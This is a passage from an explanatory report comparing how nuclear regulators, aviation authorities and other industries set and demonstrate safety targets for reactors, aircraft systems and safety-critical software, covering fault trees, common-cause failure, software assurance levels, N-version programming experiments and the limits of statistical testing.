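- **A risk assessment for other accidents.** Applicants must use "comprehensive risk metrics", meaning measures of the plant's overall risk, and meet objectives for them that the NRC finds acceptable.
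- **Defence in depth.** For these other accidents, the safety analysis may not rely exclusively on one engineered feature, human action or procedure, however robust it is.

According to the NRC's published reply to comments (2026), one commenter objected that the 250 mSv dose limit was too high. The commenter noted that US emergency guidance recommends sheltering or evacuation at 10–50 mSv, and considered 100 mSv a suitable maximum. The NRC kept its limit for consistency with its other rules and described it as a design tool, not an acceptable dose for the public. Another commenter objected that a dose limit does not measure risk unless the rule also specifies how often that dose may occur. The NRC replied that it leaves frequency to the assessment of other accidents, so limits on frequency depend mainly on the metrics that applicants propose.

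NRC staff put the health objectives in an early draft of Part 53 and discussed alternatives in *Alternative Approaches Considered for Selected Topics*. In March 2024, the commissioners had the objectives removed from the rule. The public proposal of October 2024 required comprehensive risk metrics instead, and its explanation mentioned the health objectives as one acceptable choice. The NRC describes the final rule in the same way.

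Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) instead reports that officials listed a proposal on health objectives among the changes in the final rule. The officials may have been thinking of the earlier draft. In a related change, applicants may now use other systematic methods of evaluating risk in place of a full probabilistic assessment, as the NRC's reply to comments makes clear.

Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticizes the rule for not defining a single, transparent standard for acceptable safety, but otherwise regards it as an improvement. Another commenter worried that a subjective requirement would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones. The NRC answers that no single requirement decides whether a plant is safe enough, and that core damage may have no useful meaning for some designs. In a molten salt reactor, for example, the fuel can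 be liquid from the start.

This is a good reason to leave core damage out of a rule for all reactors, but a weaker reason to leave out a limit on public risk, since a neighbour's chance of dying means the same thing whatever the design. Many applicants will probably use the health objectives anyway, because inventing a new measure and persuading the NRC to accept it would take time. The NRC plans further guidance on how to propose a new measure.

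Part 53 also differs from aviation rules in how it treats single failures. The older reactor rules require safety systems to work even if any one component fails. The NRC's *Part 53* web page explains that the new rule drops this requirement because it took no account of how much each component mattered to safety. A designer may now leave a component without a backup if the plant has another way to deal with the accident. The FAA does not allow this where a single failure would be catastrophic.

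Part 53 may soon change. It is one of eight sets of regulations covered by another proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*.

### Safety integrity levels

Many other industries, including chemical manufacturing, use the international standard IEC 61508 for electronic protection systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level has one target range for failures in systems that act no more than once a year and another for systems that act more often or run continuously.

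| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers choose the level by comparing the risk without the protection system to the tolerable risk. Suppose a chemical tank would overfill and explode once in ten years without an automatic cut-off, and the owner can accept one explosion in 20,000 years. The cut-off must then fail on no more than one demand in 2,000 (10 ÷ 20,000), which requires SIL 3.

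This method sets a target for the protection system, whereas the FAA's table sets one for the failure condition. Two chemical plants with equally dangerous tanks could therefore need different levels if one has better pumps and overfills less often. If the pumps deteriorate, the cut-off may no longer be good enough even though it has not changed.

IEC 61508 does not let engineers claim a dangerous failure rate below one in a billion hours for a single system, which is the strict end of SIL 4. The standard treats this as the best anyone could achieve with a fairly complex electronic system. Aviation sets the same limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

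### Comparing the targets

Aviation sets failure targets per flight hour, while the nuclear industry sets them per reactor-year. A year has 8,760 hours, so one core damage accident in 100,000 reactor-years is one in 876 million reactor-hours, or a chance of about one in a billion per hour.

The core damage figure includes every cause, from stuck valves to earthquakes and operators' mistakes, while the similar aviation limit applies to only one failure condition. It is better to compare the core damage figure with the allowance for all of an aircraft's systems together, which is one in 10 million per flight hour. By that measure, the target for new reactors is nearly 100 times stricter.

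Much of the difference disappears over a lifetime, because a reactor runs for many more hours. An airliner that flew 60,000 hours at its full systems allowance would have a 0.6% chance of a catastrophic failure. A reactor that ran for 60 years at the target for existing plants would have the same chance of core damage, or a 0.06% chance at the target for new plants. The outcomes also differ, since a catastrophic failure usually destroys the aircraft, while a containment may hold nearly everything that escapes from a damaged core.

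The world has a little over 400 power reactors in operation. The table shows what would happen if 400 reactors exactly met each target.

| Target | Frequency per reactor-year | Average time between accidents | Chance of at least one in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage: US goal, and IAEA advisers' target for existing plants | 1 in 10,000 | 25 years | 80% |
| Core damage: IAEA advisers' target for new plants | 1 in 100,000 | 250 years | 15% |
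| Large release: US goal for new designs | 1 in 1 million | 2,500 years | 1.6% |

Across the world, the target for existing plants would allow about four core damage accidents in a century, even though it sounds strict for a single reactor. The calculation assumes that reactors fail independently. When one flood damages three cores, as at Fukushima, the same average number of damaged cores comes from fewer, larger accidents.

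A per-reactor target also protects less as the number of reactors grows. If companies built 4,000 small reactors that all met the stricter core damage target, one would suffer core damage every 25 years on average. Each would contain less radioactive material than a large plant, so the harm might be smaller, but the public would hear of core damage as often as with 400 large reactors at the older target.

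## Designing to the target: redundancy, diversity and assurance levels

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to a whole failure condition, so engineers use a fault tree to work out what it requires of each part. The tree has the failure condition at the top and branches down through its causes to failures of single components.

### A fault tree for two channels

Suppose an aircraft has two computer channels, either of which can move the elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose up and down. Losing both channels is catastrophic. Each channel needs its computer, its sensor and its power supply, so it fails if any of them fails. Engineers join such causes with an OR gate and add the rates. If the computer fails 4 times in a million hours, the sensor 5 times and the power supply once, the channel fails 10 times in a million hours, or once in 100,000 hours.

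The aircraft loses control only if both channels fail, so engineers join them with an AND gate and multiply their failure probabilities. On a one-hour flight that starts with both channels working, the chance of losing both is one in 10 billion (1/100,000 × 1/100,000), a tenth of the limit. Engineers can also work down from the limit. Two equal channels meet it if each fails no more than once in about 32,000 hours, counting failures of its computer, sensor and power supply together.

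The multiplication assumes that the channels fail independently. The beta factor is the fraction of a channel's failures whose cause also disables the other channels. If beta is 1%, shared causes disable both channels once in 10 million hours (1/100 × 1/100,000). On the fault tree, the shared cause bypasses the AND gate because it alone is enough to cause the catastrophe.

| Design | All channels fail by coincidence, per hour | A shared cause disables all, per hour | Total, per hour |
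|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels, no shared cause | 1 in 10 billion | None | 1 in 10 billion |
| Two channels, beta 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 10 million |
| Three channels, beta 1% | 1 in a million billion | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 10 million |
| Two channels, each ten times more reliable, beta 1% | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 100 million |

With a beta of 1%, the two-channel design misses the limit by a factor of 100, and a third channel makes almost no difference. The original channels would meet the limit only if beta were about 0.01%. The scoring method in IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels, gives beta values from 0.5% to 10%.

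Beta factors are rough, since they come from checklists or from records of similar equipment. Nuclear engineers use them, along with more detailed models of the same kind, in risk assessments. Aircraft makers rely more on finding and removing each shared cause of failure.

### Failures that stay hidden

The second channel might instead be an idle backup that can fail without anyone noticing. By the FAA's example, if there were a one-in-1,000 chance that the backup had already failed, the elevator channel could fail only about once in a million hours. It fails once in 100,000 hours, so technicians would have to test the backup ten times as often.

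Meeting the overall limit is still not enough. If two failures are catastrophic together and one can stay hidden for more than one flight, the FAA limits each of them separately. The hidden failure may be present with a probability of at most one in 1,000, and the other may occur about once in 100,000 hours at most. A worked example for a 2.5-hour flight includes these pairs:

| Chance that the hidden failure is present | Rate of the other failure, per hour | Chance of both, per flight | Result |
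|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion | Rejected: the hidden failure is too likely |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2 billion | Rejected: the other failure is too frequent |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 600 billion | Accepted |

The example has seven combinations of failures. Their combined probability is about 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, which is within the catastrophic limit, but the design still does not comply. The separate limits exist because a fleet average can hide a dangerous aircraft. An aircraft whose backup has already failed may fly for weeks with only one part preventing a catastrophe, while the aircraft with working backups keep the average low.

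### Assurance levels for software

This arithmetic does not work for software faults. A program fails as often as its inputs trigger its faults, and engineers cannot estimate that rate for a fault they have not found.

The FAA acknowledges that testing every case may be impossible for complex systems because nobody can determine all their states. It accepts development assurance instead, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The severity of the failure determines how rigorous this work must be.

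Aviation has five assurance levels, A to E. For software, DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, lists the objectives that developers must meet. For some objectives, someone other than the author of the work must do the checking.

| Level | Worst failure | Objectives | Objectives with an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
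| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

At level A, developers trace every requirement to the code and tests, and all the code back to a requirement, to find code with no stated purpose. They test abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. They must also verify any machine instructions the compiler adds that do not correspond to the source code.

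The A320's rule for ground spoilers shows what it means to test every condition. In simplified form, the spoilers deploy if both main landing gears carry weight or if the wheels are spinning. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Left gear carries weight | Right gear carries weight | Wheels spinning | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Deploy |
| No | Yes | No | Stay shut |
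| Yes | No | No | Stay shut |
| Yes | No | Yes | Deploy |

The top two rows differ only in the left gear, so they show that the left gear matters. Other pairs of rows do the same for the right gear and the wheels.

The two middle rows describe a one-sided touchdown on sliding wheels, as at Warsaw in 1993. The software would pass both tests, because its specification required the spoilers to stay shut. Even complete level A testing only checks the code against its requirements, so it cannot show that the requirements are right. Engineers have to check the requirements separately, by analysis, simulation and flight tests.

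DO-178C does not attach a failure rate to any software level. Level A software may be part of a system with a failure limit of one in a billion per flight hour, but nobody has shown that the software itself fails that rarely. The level depends on the severity grade, so if analysts grade a failure too low, the software that could cause it also gets less checking.

### How architecture can lower a level

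Level A work is expensive, so manufacturers would rather not apply it to everything. SAE's ARP4754, a guideline for aircraft development that the FAA recognises, allows lower levels when a catastrophe requires errors in two independent functions. The manufacturer can develop one function to level A and the other to level C or higher, depending on how severe the effects of an error in the second function alone could be. Alternatively, it can develop both to level B.

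Suppose a computer controls a valve and a separate monitor closes it if the pressure gets too high. If it would take errors in both to destroy the aircraft, the manufacturer might develop the simple monitor to level A and the complicated controller to level C, which concentrates the effort on the part that is easier to check.

The two functions need different requirements and separate development. Two copies of one program do not qualify, and neither do two programs written from the same faulty requirement. Accepting two level B developments in place of one at level A is a matter of judgement rather than calculation, and it is only as sound as the claim that their errors will not coincide.

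### The nuclear counterpart

The nuclear standard IEC 61226 puts functions in categories A to C. Software for category A functions must follow IEC 60880, and software for categories B and C follows the less demanding IEC 62138. IEC 60880 favours simple programs that repeat the same cycle at fixed intervals, because engineers can predict their timing and test them more thoroughly.

IEC 61226 has suggested that builders claim no better than about one failure in 10,000 demands for a single software-based system, even one developed to the highest standard. A plant with a stricter target needs a second system that is unlikely to share the first one's faults.

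American plants follow IEEE standards instead. The NRC (2025) has proposed adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, which covers power, instruments and controls in safety systems.

### Separate programs for the same job

A spare copy of a program has the same faults as the original, so the obvious remedy is diversity, giving the same function to separately designed systems. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that how much this helps depends on how far the programs' design faults cause independent failures.

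In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers accepted each version after it passed 200 random tests, then ran it on a million more.

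Individually, the versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. In a passage that the engineer Jack Ganssle quotes on his blog, the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for "the particular problem that was programmed".

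Voting still helped. Across the 2,925 possible groups of three from the 27 versions, at least two members were wrong on an average of 37 inputs in a million, a failure rate 19 times lower than that of a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 in a million, so an engineer who multiplied the versions' failure rates would have underestimated the true rate more than thirtyfold.

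Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to their causes and concluded that small changes, such as using a different programming language for each version, would not have prevented many of the joint failures.

A model by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explains how programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on each of them but never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on one in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10), a hundred times as often.

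Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped develop N-version programming, and his colleagues disputed the experiment, arguing that the students had not followed the disciplined process the method requires. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested the assumption that versions fail independently, not whether using several versions is ever useful. The assumption matters because Avižienis had suggested combining unverified versions to gain reliability at lower cost. That saving is hard to justify if the versions share faults that verification would have found.

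Les Hatton argued in 1997 that several versions were still better value than one, because developers struggle to make a single program many times more reliable. His critics replied that he had assumed voting would help at least as much when the individual programs were better, an assumption they said other data cast doubt on. In 2005 Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still called the correlation of faults between versions a debatable topic.

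Cost used to limit such experiments, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs cheap enough to try many versions again. Versions from one model may share even more faults than the students' programs did, because the same training produced them all. Anyone who wants credit for them in a safety argument should measure how often they fail together.

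### A simpler, different backup

The model of hard inputs suggests that diversity works better when two systems measure different things and work on different principles, because an input that is hard for one may be easy for the other. When a reactor's cooling pumps stop, for example, the main protection system might detect the low flow of coolant while the backup responds to the rise in pressure, so the two do not need to share a sensor, a specification or a program.

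US design criteria require this kind of diversity in protection systems as far as practical. They also require two independent ways to control the chain reaction, based on different design principles. One uses control rods, and the other can use a neutron-absorbing liquid.

The two circuit breakers that stuck at Salem in 1983 were the same type and both poorly maintained, so the second gave little protection. In 1984 the NRC began requiring extra equipment, diverse from the normal trip system, for cases where the reactor fails to trip during an expected disturbance. Depending on the design, this equipment either inserts the control rods by another route or starts emergency cooling water and stops the turbine.

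A backup can be much simpler than the main system because it only has to prevent serious harm, not keep the plant running smoothly. A few relays with fixed settings may be enough, and engineers can test every combination of their inputs. Britain's Sizewell B pairs a computer-based protection system with a hard-wired one. But the extra equipment needs maintenance and can cause unneeded trips. Designers must also decide which command takes priority if the two systems disagree.

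### What the NRC asks about digital systems

American regulators worried about common-cause failures long before reactors had digital protection. In 1969 they asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for such failures. In 1993 the NRC adopted a policy for digital systems that required a diverse backup wherever a common-cause failure could disable a safety function.

The commissioners made the policy more flexible in 2023. NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), written for the agency's reviewers, builds on its four points:

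1. Applicants must assess whether the plant has enough defence in depth and diversity to cope with a common failure of the digital system. The more the system matters to risk, the more thorough the assessment must be.
2. They must analyse each such failure, using realistic assumptions about the plant, a risk assessment, or both.
3. They must show that each failure is reasonably prevented, reasonably mitigated or not significant to risk. Otherwise they must provide a diverse backup, which may be automatic or manual and need not be safety-grade equipment.
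4. The control room must have displays and controls that the same failure is unlikely to disable, so that operators can start critical safety functions by hand. Applicants may propose another approach that is equally safe.

An applicant can rule out a common-cause failure by testing only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, and few digital systems are simple enough for that. A device with 20 on-off inputs has about a million combinations and about a trillion sequences of two combinations. At 1,000 tests a second, testing those sequences alone would take 35 years.

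Alternatively, the applicant can build diversity into the digital system itself. Each part must then be able to perform the safety function alone, and the parts must not share a power supply, memory or maintenance tools if a failure there could disable the function. The NRC has a method that scores a system's diversity, but nobody has benchmarked it, so reviewers should not accept a score as the only justification.

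If neither approach works, the applicant can show that the consequences would be tolerable. If the failure coincides with a disturbance expected during the plant's life, the radioactive release must not exceed 10% of the dose guideline, and the cooling system's sealed boundary must hold. If it coincides with a rarer accident, the release may reach the full guideline, but both that boundary and the containment must hold.

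Reviewers also consider unwanted actions. The NRC warns that partial operation can be worse than none. If only half of an emergency cooling system starts but the display shows a full start, operators may take longer to find the problem than if nothing had started.

The option to show that a failure is "not risk significant" is the weakest part of the new policy. The NRC says in the same guidance that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are, and that some risk models leave out the details of digital systems. An applicant can avoid relying on a doubtful probability by assuming the failure has happened and calculating how much the risk of core damage rises. The probability hardly matters if the rise is small, but if it is large, a diverse backup is much easier to defend than a low probability estimate.

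The NRC is still working on the subject and released a two-volume draft, *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, in March 2026.

### Checking a claim of independence

Two channels look independent on a fault tree unless someone has drawn the connection between them. The FAA describes three analyses for finding connections the tree omits.

In a zonal safety analysis, engineers examine each area of the aircraft to see what is installed there, how pipes and cables are routed, and whether one part could damage its neighbours. This can reveal hazards that separate analyses of each system may miss, such as a hydraulic pipe leaking onto an electronics rack below it.

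**Particular risk analysis** starts with an outside event, such as a fire, a burst tyre, lightning or a bird strike, and follows the damage through every system it reaches. In 1989 the fan disc in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems, but their pipes ran close together in the tail, and the burst disabled all three, leaving the pilots with almost no control. More than 110 of the 296 people on board died in the crash landing.

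In **common mode analysis**, engineers check whether one error could defeat everything beneath each AND gate on the fault tree. The error might be in the specification, design, manufacture or maintenance. In May 1983, mechanics at Eastern Air Lines left out the same oil seals on all three engines of an airliner. All three engines leaked oil and stopped in flight, though the crew restarted one and landed safely. The engines were physically separate, but the same team had serviced them in the same way. Having different people service each engine, or servicing them on different days, makes such an error less likely to affect them all.

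For digital channels, a reviewer can ask similar questions about the specification, compiler, clock, network and test equipment. Working out how small a beta factor the manufacturer's claim implies also helps. If each channel fails once in 100,000 hours and the manufacturer claims that the pair fails once in a billion hours, fewer than one channel failure in 10,000 can have a shared cause. No manufacturer will have seen enough failures to confirm that fraction from records, so the case must rest on how thoroughly engineers have looked for shared causes and removed them.

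## Showing that the target is met: testing, argument and the service record

Engineers have to show that the system they designed meets its target. The most direct evidence is a long test in which the system never fails.

### How long a test must run

If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). Engineers often ask for 95% confidence, which means that a system at the limit would pass the test only 5% of the time, and a worse one less often. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/λ. For a limit of one failure per billion hours, the test must last about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years.

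The same reasoning works for systems that act on demand. If a shutdown system fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Showing with 95% confidence that the fraction is no higher than p again takes about 3 ÷ p demands without a failure. For 99% confidence, it takes about 4.6 ÷ p.

| Claimed limit | Failure-free test for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
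|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| 1 failure in 100,000 hours | 34 years | 53 years |
| 1 failure in 10 million hours | 3,400 years | 5,300 years |
| 1 failure in a billion hours | 340,000 years | 530,000 years |

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that an advisory annex to IEC 61508 uses the same multipliers. Modest reliability claims are practical to test. At Britain's Dungeness B nuclear station, engineers ran 395 tests on replacement software without a failure. A program that failed on one demand in 100 would have passed them all only 1.9% of the time (0.99^395), so the engineers could claim a failure rate below one in 100 with 98% confidence.

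One failure would lengthen the longest 95% test in the table from three billion hours to about 4.7 billion, assuming the engineers leave the fault in place. If they repair it, they have a different program and must restart the test. Even a system with a tenth of the permitted failure rate would have about a 26% chance of failing at least once in three billion hours.

### What the calculation assumes

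Testers must choose each input as often as it would occur in service. The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4, but it flew a different trajectory, and the software failed on the first launch in 1996. Thousands of successful runs on Ariane 4 trajectories would not have predicted this failure.

The trials must also be independent, with the same chance of failure each time. Daniels and Tudor argue that software often doesn't meet this condition because it retains state between runs. They give the example of a program with a counter that wraps round to zero after 65,535, which could run correctly 65,535 times and then fail on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February could run from March 2016 to February 2020 without failing. Running a million copies for an hour each would not reveal either problem.

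Defenders of statistical testing can partly answer this objection by using longer trials. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, treat a whole flight as one trial for an aircraft and a whole emergency as one trial for a shutdown system. If the computer restarts before each trial, little carries over from the last one. This doesn't address faults that depend on the calendar date or appear only after months of continuous running.

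Two further assumptions are that the system stays the same and that testers recognise every failure. Software changes often, and even a small change can introduce a fault. Recognising failures usually requires a second program to work out the right answer. If both programs contain the same mistake, the test will record a success.

### The two arguments of 1993

Some researchers hoped to use other evidence to avoid impossibly long tests. Two 1993 papers examined the main alternatives and found that none was enough.

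In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined the idea of validating NASA's flight computers by running tests faster than real time. This works for systems that seldom have to act. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to a failure rate of one in a billion 10-hour missions should take about 16 months. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so the same testing would take over a million years. This difference helps explain why engineers can test reactor shutdown systems much more convincingly than flight controls.

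Reliability growth models do not appear to shorten testing enough to make it practical for flight-control software. Developers test a program, fix each fault they find, and use the trend to predict how often the latest version will fail. Butler and Finelli applied this method to published data from six programs. One of them failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet a flight-control target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take 340,000 years of real-time testing. The figures for the six programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

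Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found a milder version of the same trend in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so later fixes remove faults that rarely caused any. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and developers can rule this out only by running the program for another long period.

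Redundant versions of a program may not fail independently, as Knight and Leveson found in their experiment. Butler and Finelli imagine a system in which three versions of a program vote once a second and each version fails on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

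Testers also cannot establish independence by looking for joint failures. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, rather than the once in 10 billion that independence would predict, a test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% chance of finding no joint failure. Experiments can therefore show that programs are not independent, as Knight and Leveson's did, but cannot confirm independence at the level that aircraft need.

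Littlewood and Strigini also considered the argument that a program is reliable because its developers followed good practice. Suppose a method has produced n programs and all of them met their targets. An observer who began with no opinion about the method should put the chance that the next program will meet its target at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so the next program still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because nobody can confirm that the first ten programs met a target of one in a billion.

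Mathematical proof is more powerful than testing because it can cover every input. But a proof may contain an error, and so may the description of the system and its surroundings on which it relies. A proof that the A320's spoiler software matched its specification would not have prevented the Warsaw accident.

All this evidence combined supports a somewhat stronger claim than any one part of it, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it would still fall far short of one in a billion. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. To believe after the test that it will probably run for a million hours, the observer must have more or less believed this beforehand.

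Neither paper shows that flight software is unreliable. A program may well contain no dangerous faults, but its builders cannot know this with the required confidence before it enters service. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommended designing the wider system so that it does not need such reliable software.

### The authors' review after twenty years

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their basic message still held. Cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but after millions of runs, the chance of an error in the simulator or in the program checking the answers may matter more than the number of tests.

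They also said that they had never proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though many people cited them for one. The limit depends on the system, and a shutdown program of a few lines is much easier to justify than an air traffic control network. They thought that engineers should state how confident they are in a claim, even when the answer is embarrassing. Others had used the paper to defend certification without any figure for software, on the grounds that none was possible.

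They were most disappointed by how little evidence the industry had collected. Developers had used formal proof for years, for instance, but nobody had recorded how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without such records, a new project has little basis for claiming that its methods work.

### Starting from an expert's confidence

Bayesian inference combines prior belief with test results, but the answer depends on the prior, and experts find it difficult to describe their beliefs in full. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues ask the expert for a single statement of belief and then assume the worst about whatever it leaves open.

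Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a protection system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. In the worst case consistent with this, there is a 99% chance that the system fails on exactly one demand in 2,000 and a 1% chance that it always fails. The overall probability of failure on a demand is then about one in 95 (0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0105), and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the system always fails.

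If the system then succeeds on 50 realistic demands, it cannot be one that always fails. The worst case is now a system that fails on about one demand in 50, often enough to matter but rarely enough that it could still have passed the tests. The overall probability of failure falls to 0.000573, or about one in 1,700.

This is a large improvement for 50 tests, but most of the claim's strength comes from the expert's prior belief. Without it, 50 successes would support a claim of no better than about one failure in 17 demands at 95% confidence. Establishing the expert's original statement by testing alone would take about 9,200 successful tests. The method is useful when that statement is well supported, for example by records of similar systems, and it shows how much a safety case depends on it.

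Further tests can never bring the calculated chance of failure below one in 2,000, because the worst case assigns the expert's 99% probability to exactly that value. Bishop and colleagues remove this limit by letting the expert also state a probability that the software has no faults. With enough successful tests, the calculated chance then falls towards zero.

### The probability of perfection

Bertolino and Strigini argued that it is sometimes better to estimate the probability that software has no faults than to estimate its failure rate. Software that contains no dangerous fault will not fail dangerously however long it runs. If a program has a 90% chance of containing no such fault, it has at least a 90% chance of completing its whole service life without a dangerous failure.

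A failure rate offers much less reassurance when a system is used very often. They compared three examples:

| System | Uses over its life | Chance of no failure at 1 in 1,000 per use | At 1 in 10 million | At 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system in one reactor | 60 demands | 94% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| Critical system in one airliner type | 3.6 million flights | Practically none | 70% | 99.6% |
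| Critical system in one car model | 3 billion trips | Practically none | Practically none | 5% |

For the airliner, a 90% chance of perfection is therefore worth more than proof that the system fails only once in 10 million flights. Thinking in terms of perfection also matches how engineers see their work, since when they add another review they usually hope to remove the last fault rather than lower a failure rate.

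Perfection is plausible only for simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a fixed limit, or for narrow properties that developers can prove. Estimating the probability that a program is perfect requires records of how many similar programs turned out to have faults, and these records seldom exist. If an airliner had 20 such programs, each with an independent 90% chance of being perfect, the probability that all were perfect would be only 12%.

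The approach also does not address how bad an imperfect program might be. Software with a 99% chance of being perfect can still have a 1% chance of failing on its first flight, as Ariane 5's did. Realistic testing is good at catching failures like that, so developers need it even when their main argument is that the software is probably perfect.

### What the record of flight software proves

Daniels and Tudor reply to the 1993 papers by citing the service record. They write that in nearly 30 years of service, no passenger jet has been lost because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly. About 27,000 commercial jets were flying when they wrote. They conclude that the standard has been sufficient, although regulators could not demonstrate this in advance. *Design for validation* reports that when Britain certified the A320, Brian Perry,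 a senior British aviation official, admitted that his agency could not fully verify the software.

(Tudor's company sells tools for mathematically verifying software, which the paper recommends. This gives him an interest in the remedy, but not an obvious one in the accident record.)

If aircraft with such software had flown a billion hours without a loss of this kind, the testing formula would put the group's rate below about three in a billion hours, with 95% confidence. That would be excellent, but it is an average over many programs, and a new one may be worse. A single aircraft type that flies 30 million hours over its life supports a claim of only about one failure in 10 million hours, even if its software never fails. That is 100 times the limit for catastrophic failures, and the evidence is complete only when the aircraft retire.

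The software standard's contribution is also hard to separate from that of everything else that protects an airliner. Pilots, backup systems and cautious design may have prevented some software failures from becoming accidents.

The record covers only software that departed from its requirements, so it leaves out Warsaw, both 737 MAX crashes, and an A320 that overran a runway at São Paulo in 2007, killing 199 people. One of the A320's thrust reversers was out of service, and the crew moved only one thrust lever to reverse. The software required both levers to be at idle or reverse before either reverser could deploy. Daniels and Tudor acknowledge these accidents and call requirements the weak link. It makes no difference to a passenger whether the fault is in the code or the requirements, so the record is good evidence about coding but much weaker evidence about the safety of software as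 a whole.

### Sizewell B

British regulators faced these questions in the early 1990s, when Nuclear Electric was building a pressurised water reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk. The reactor had two protection systems. Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, describes a computer-based primary system that covered all faults and a secondary system without computers that covered the more likely ones. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) states that each system had four channels and acted when two of them agreed.

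Four channels protect well against random failures. *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) reports that common-cause failure, not random failure, limited the reliability that could be claimed for either of the plant's two protection systems. The obvious concern with the primary system was its software.

Nuclear Electric needed to show that the primary system would fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. A minister told Parliament that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which then regulated British reactors, would not allow fuel loading until it had approved the safety case for both systems (Hansard, 1990). The British Computer Society objected that the program, at 100,000 lines, was too long and complex to be completely reliable. The Independent reported that the society wanted a stronger secondary system.

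The evidence for the Sizewell B primary protection system included records of how the developers had worked, ordinary tests, and extensive static analysis, in which analysts examine a program without running it. The static analysis was done after the software had been written, as the title of Ward (1993), *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*, indicates. Experts could not agree that this evidence justified claiming a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands.

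According to Bishop and colleagues, a review of the whole plant's safety case found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough for the primary system, partly because the simpler secondary system could support a stronger claim than before. The regulator accepted the primary system on this basis, using the qualitative evidence, though it and Nuclear Electric did not settle their argument about the software.

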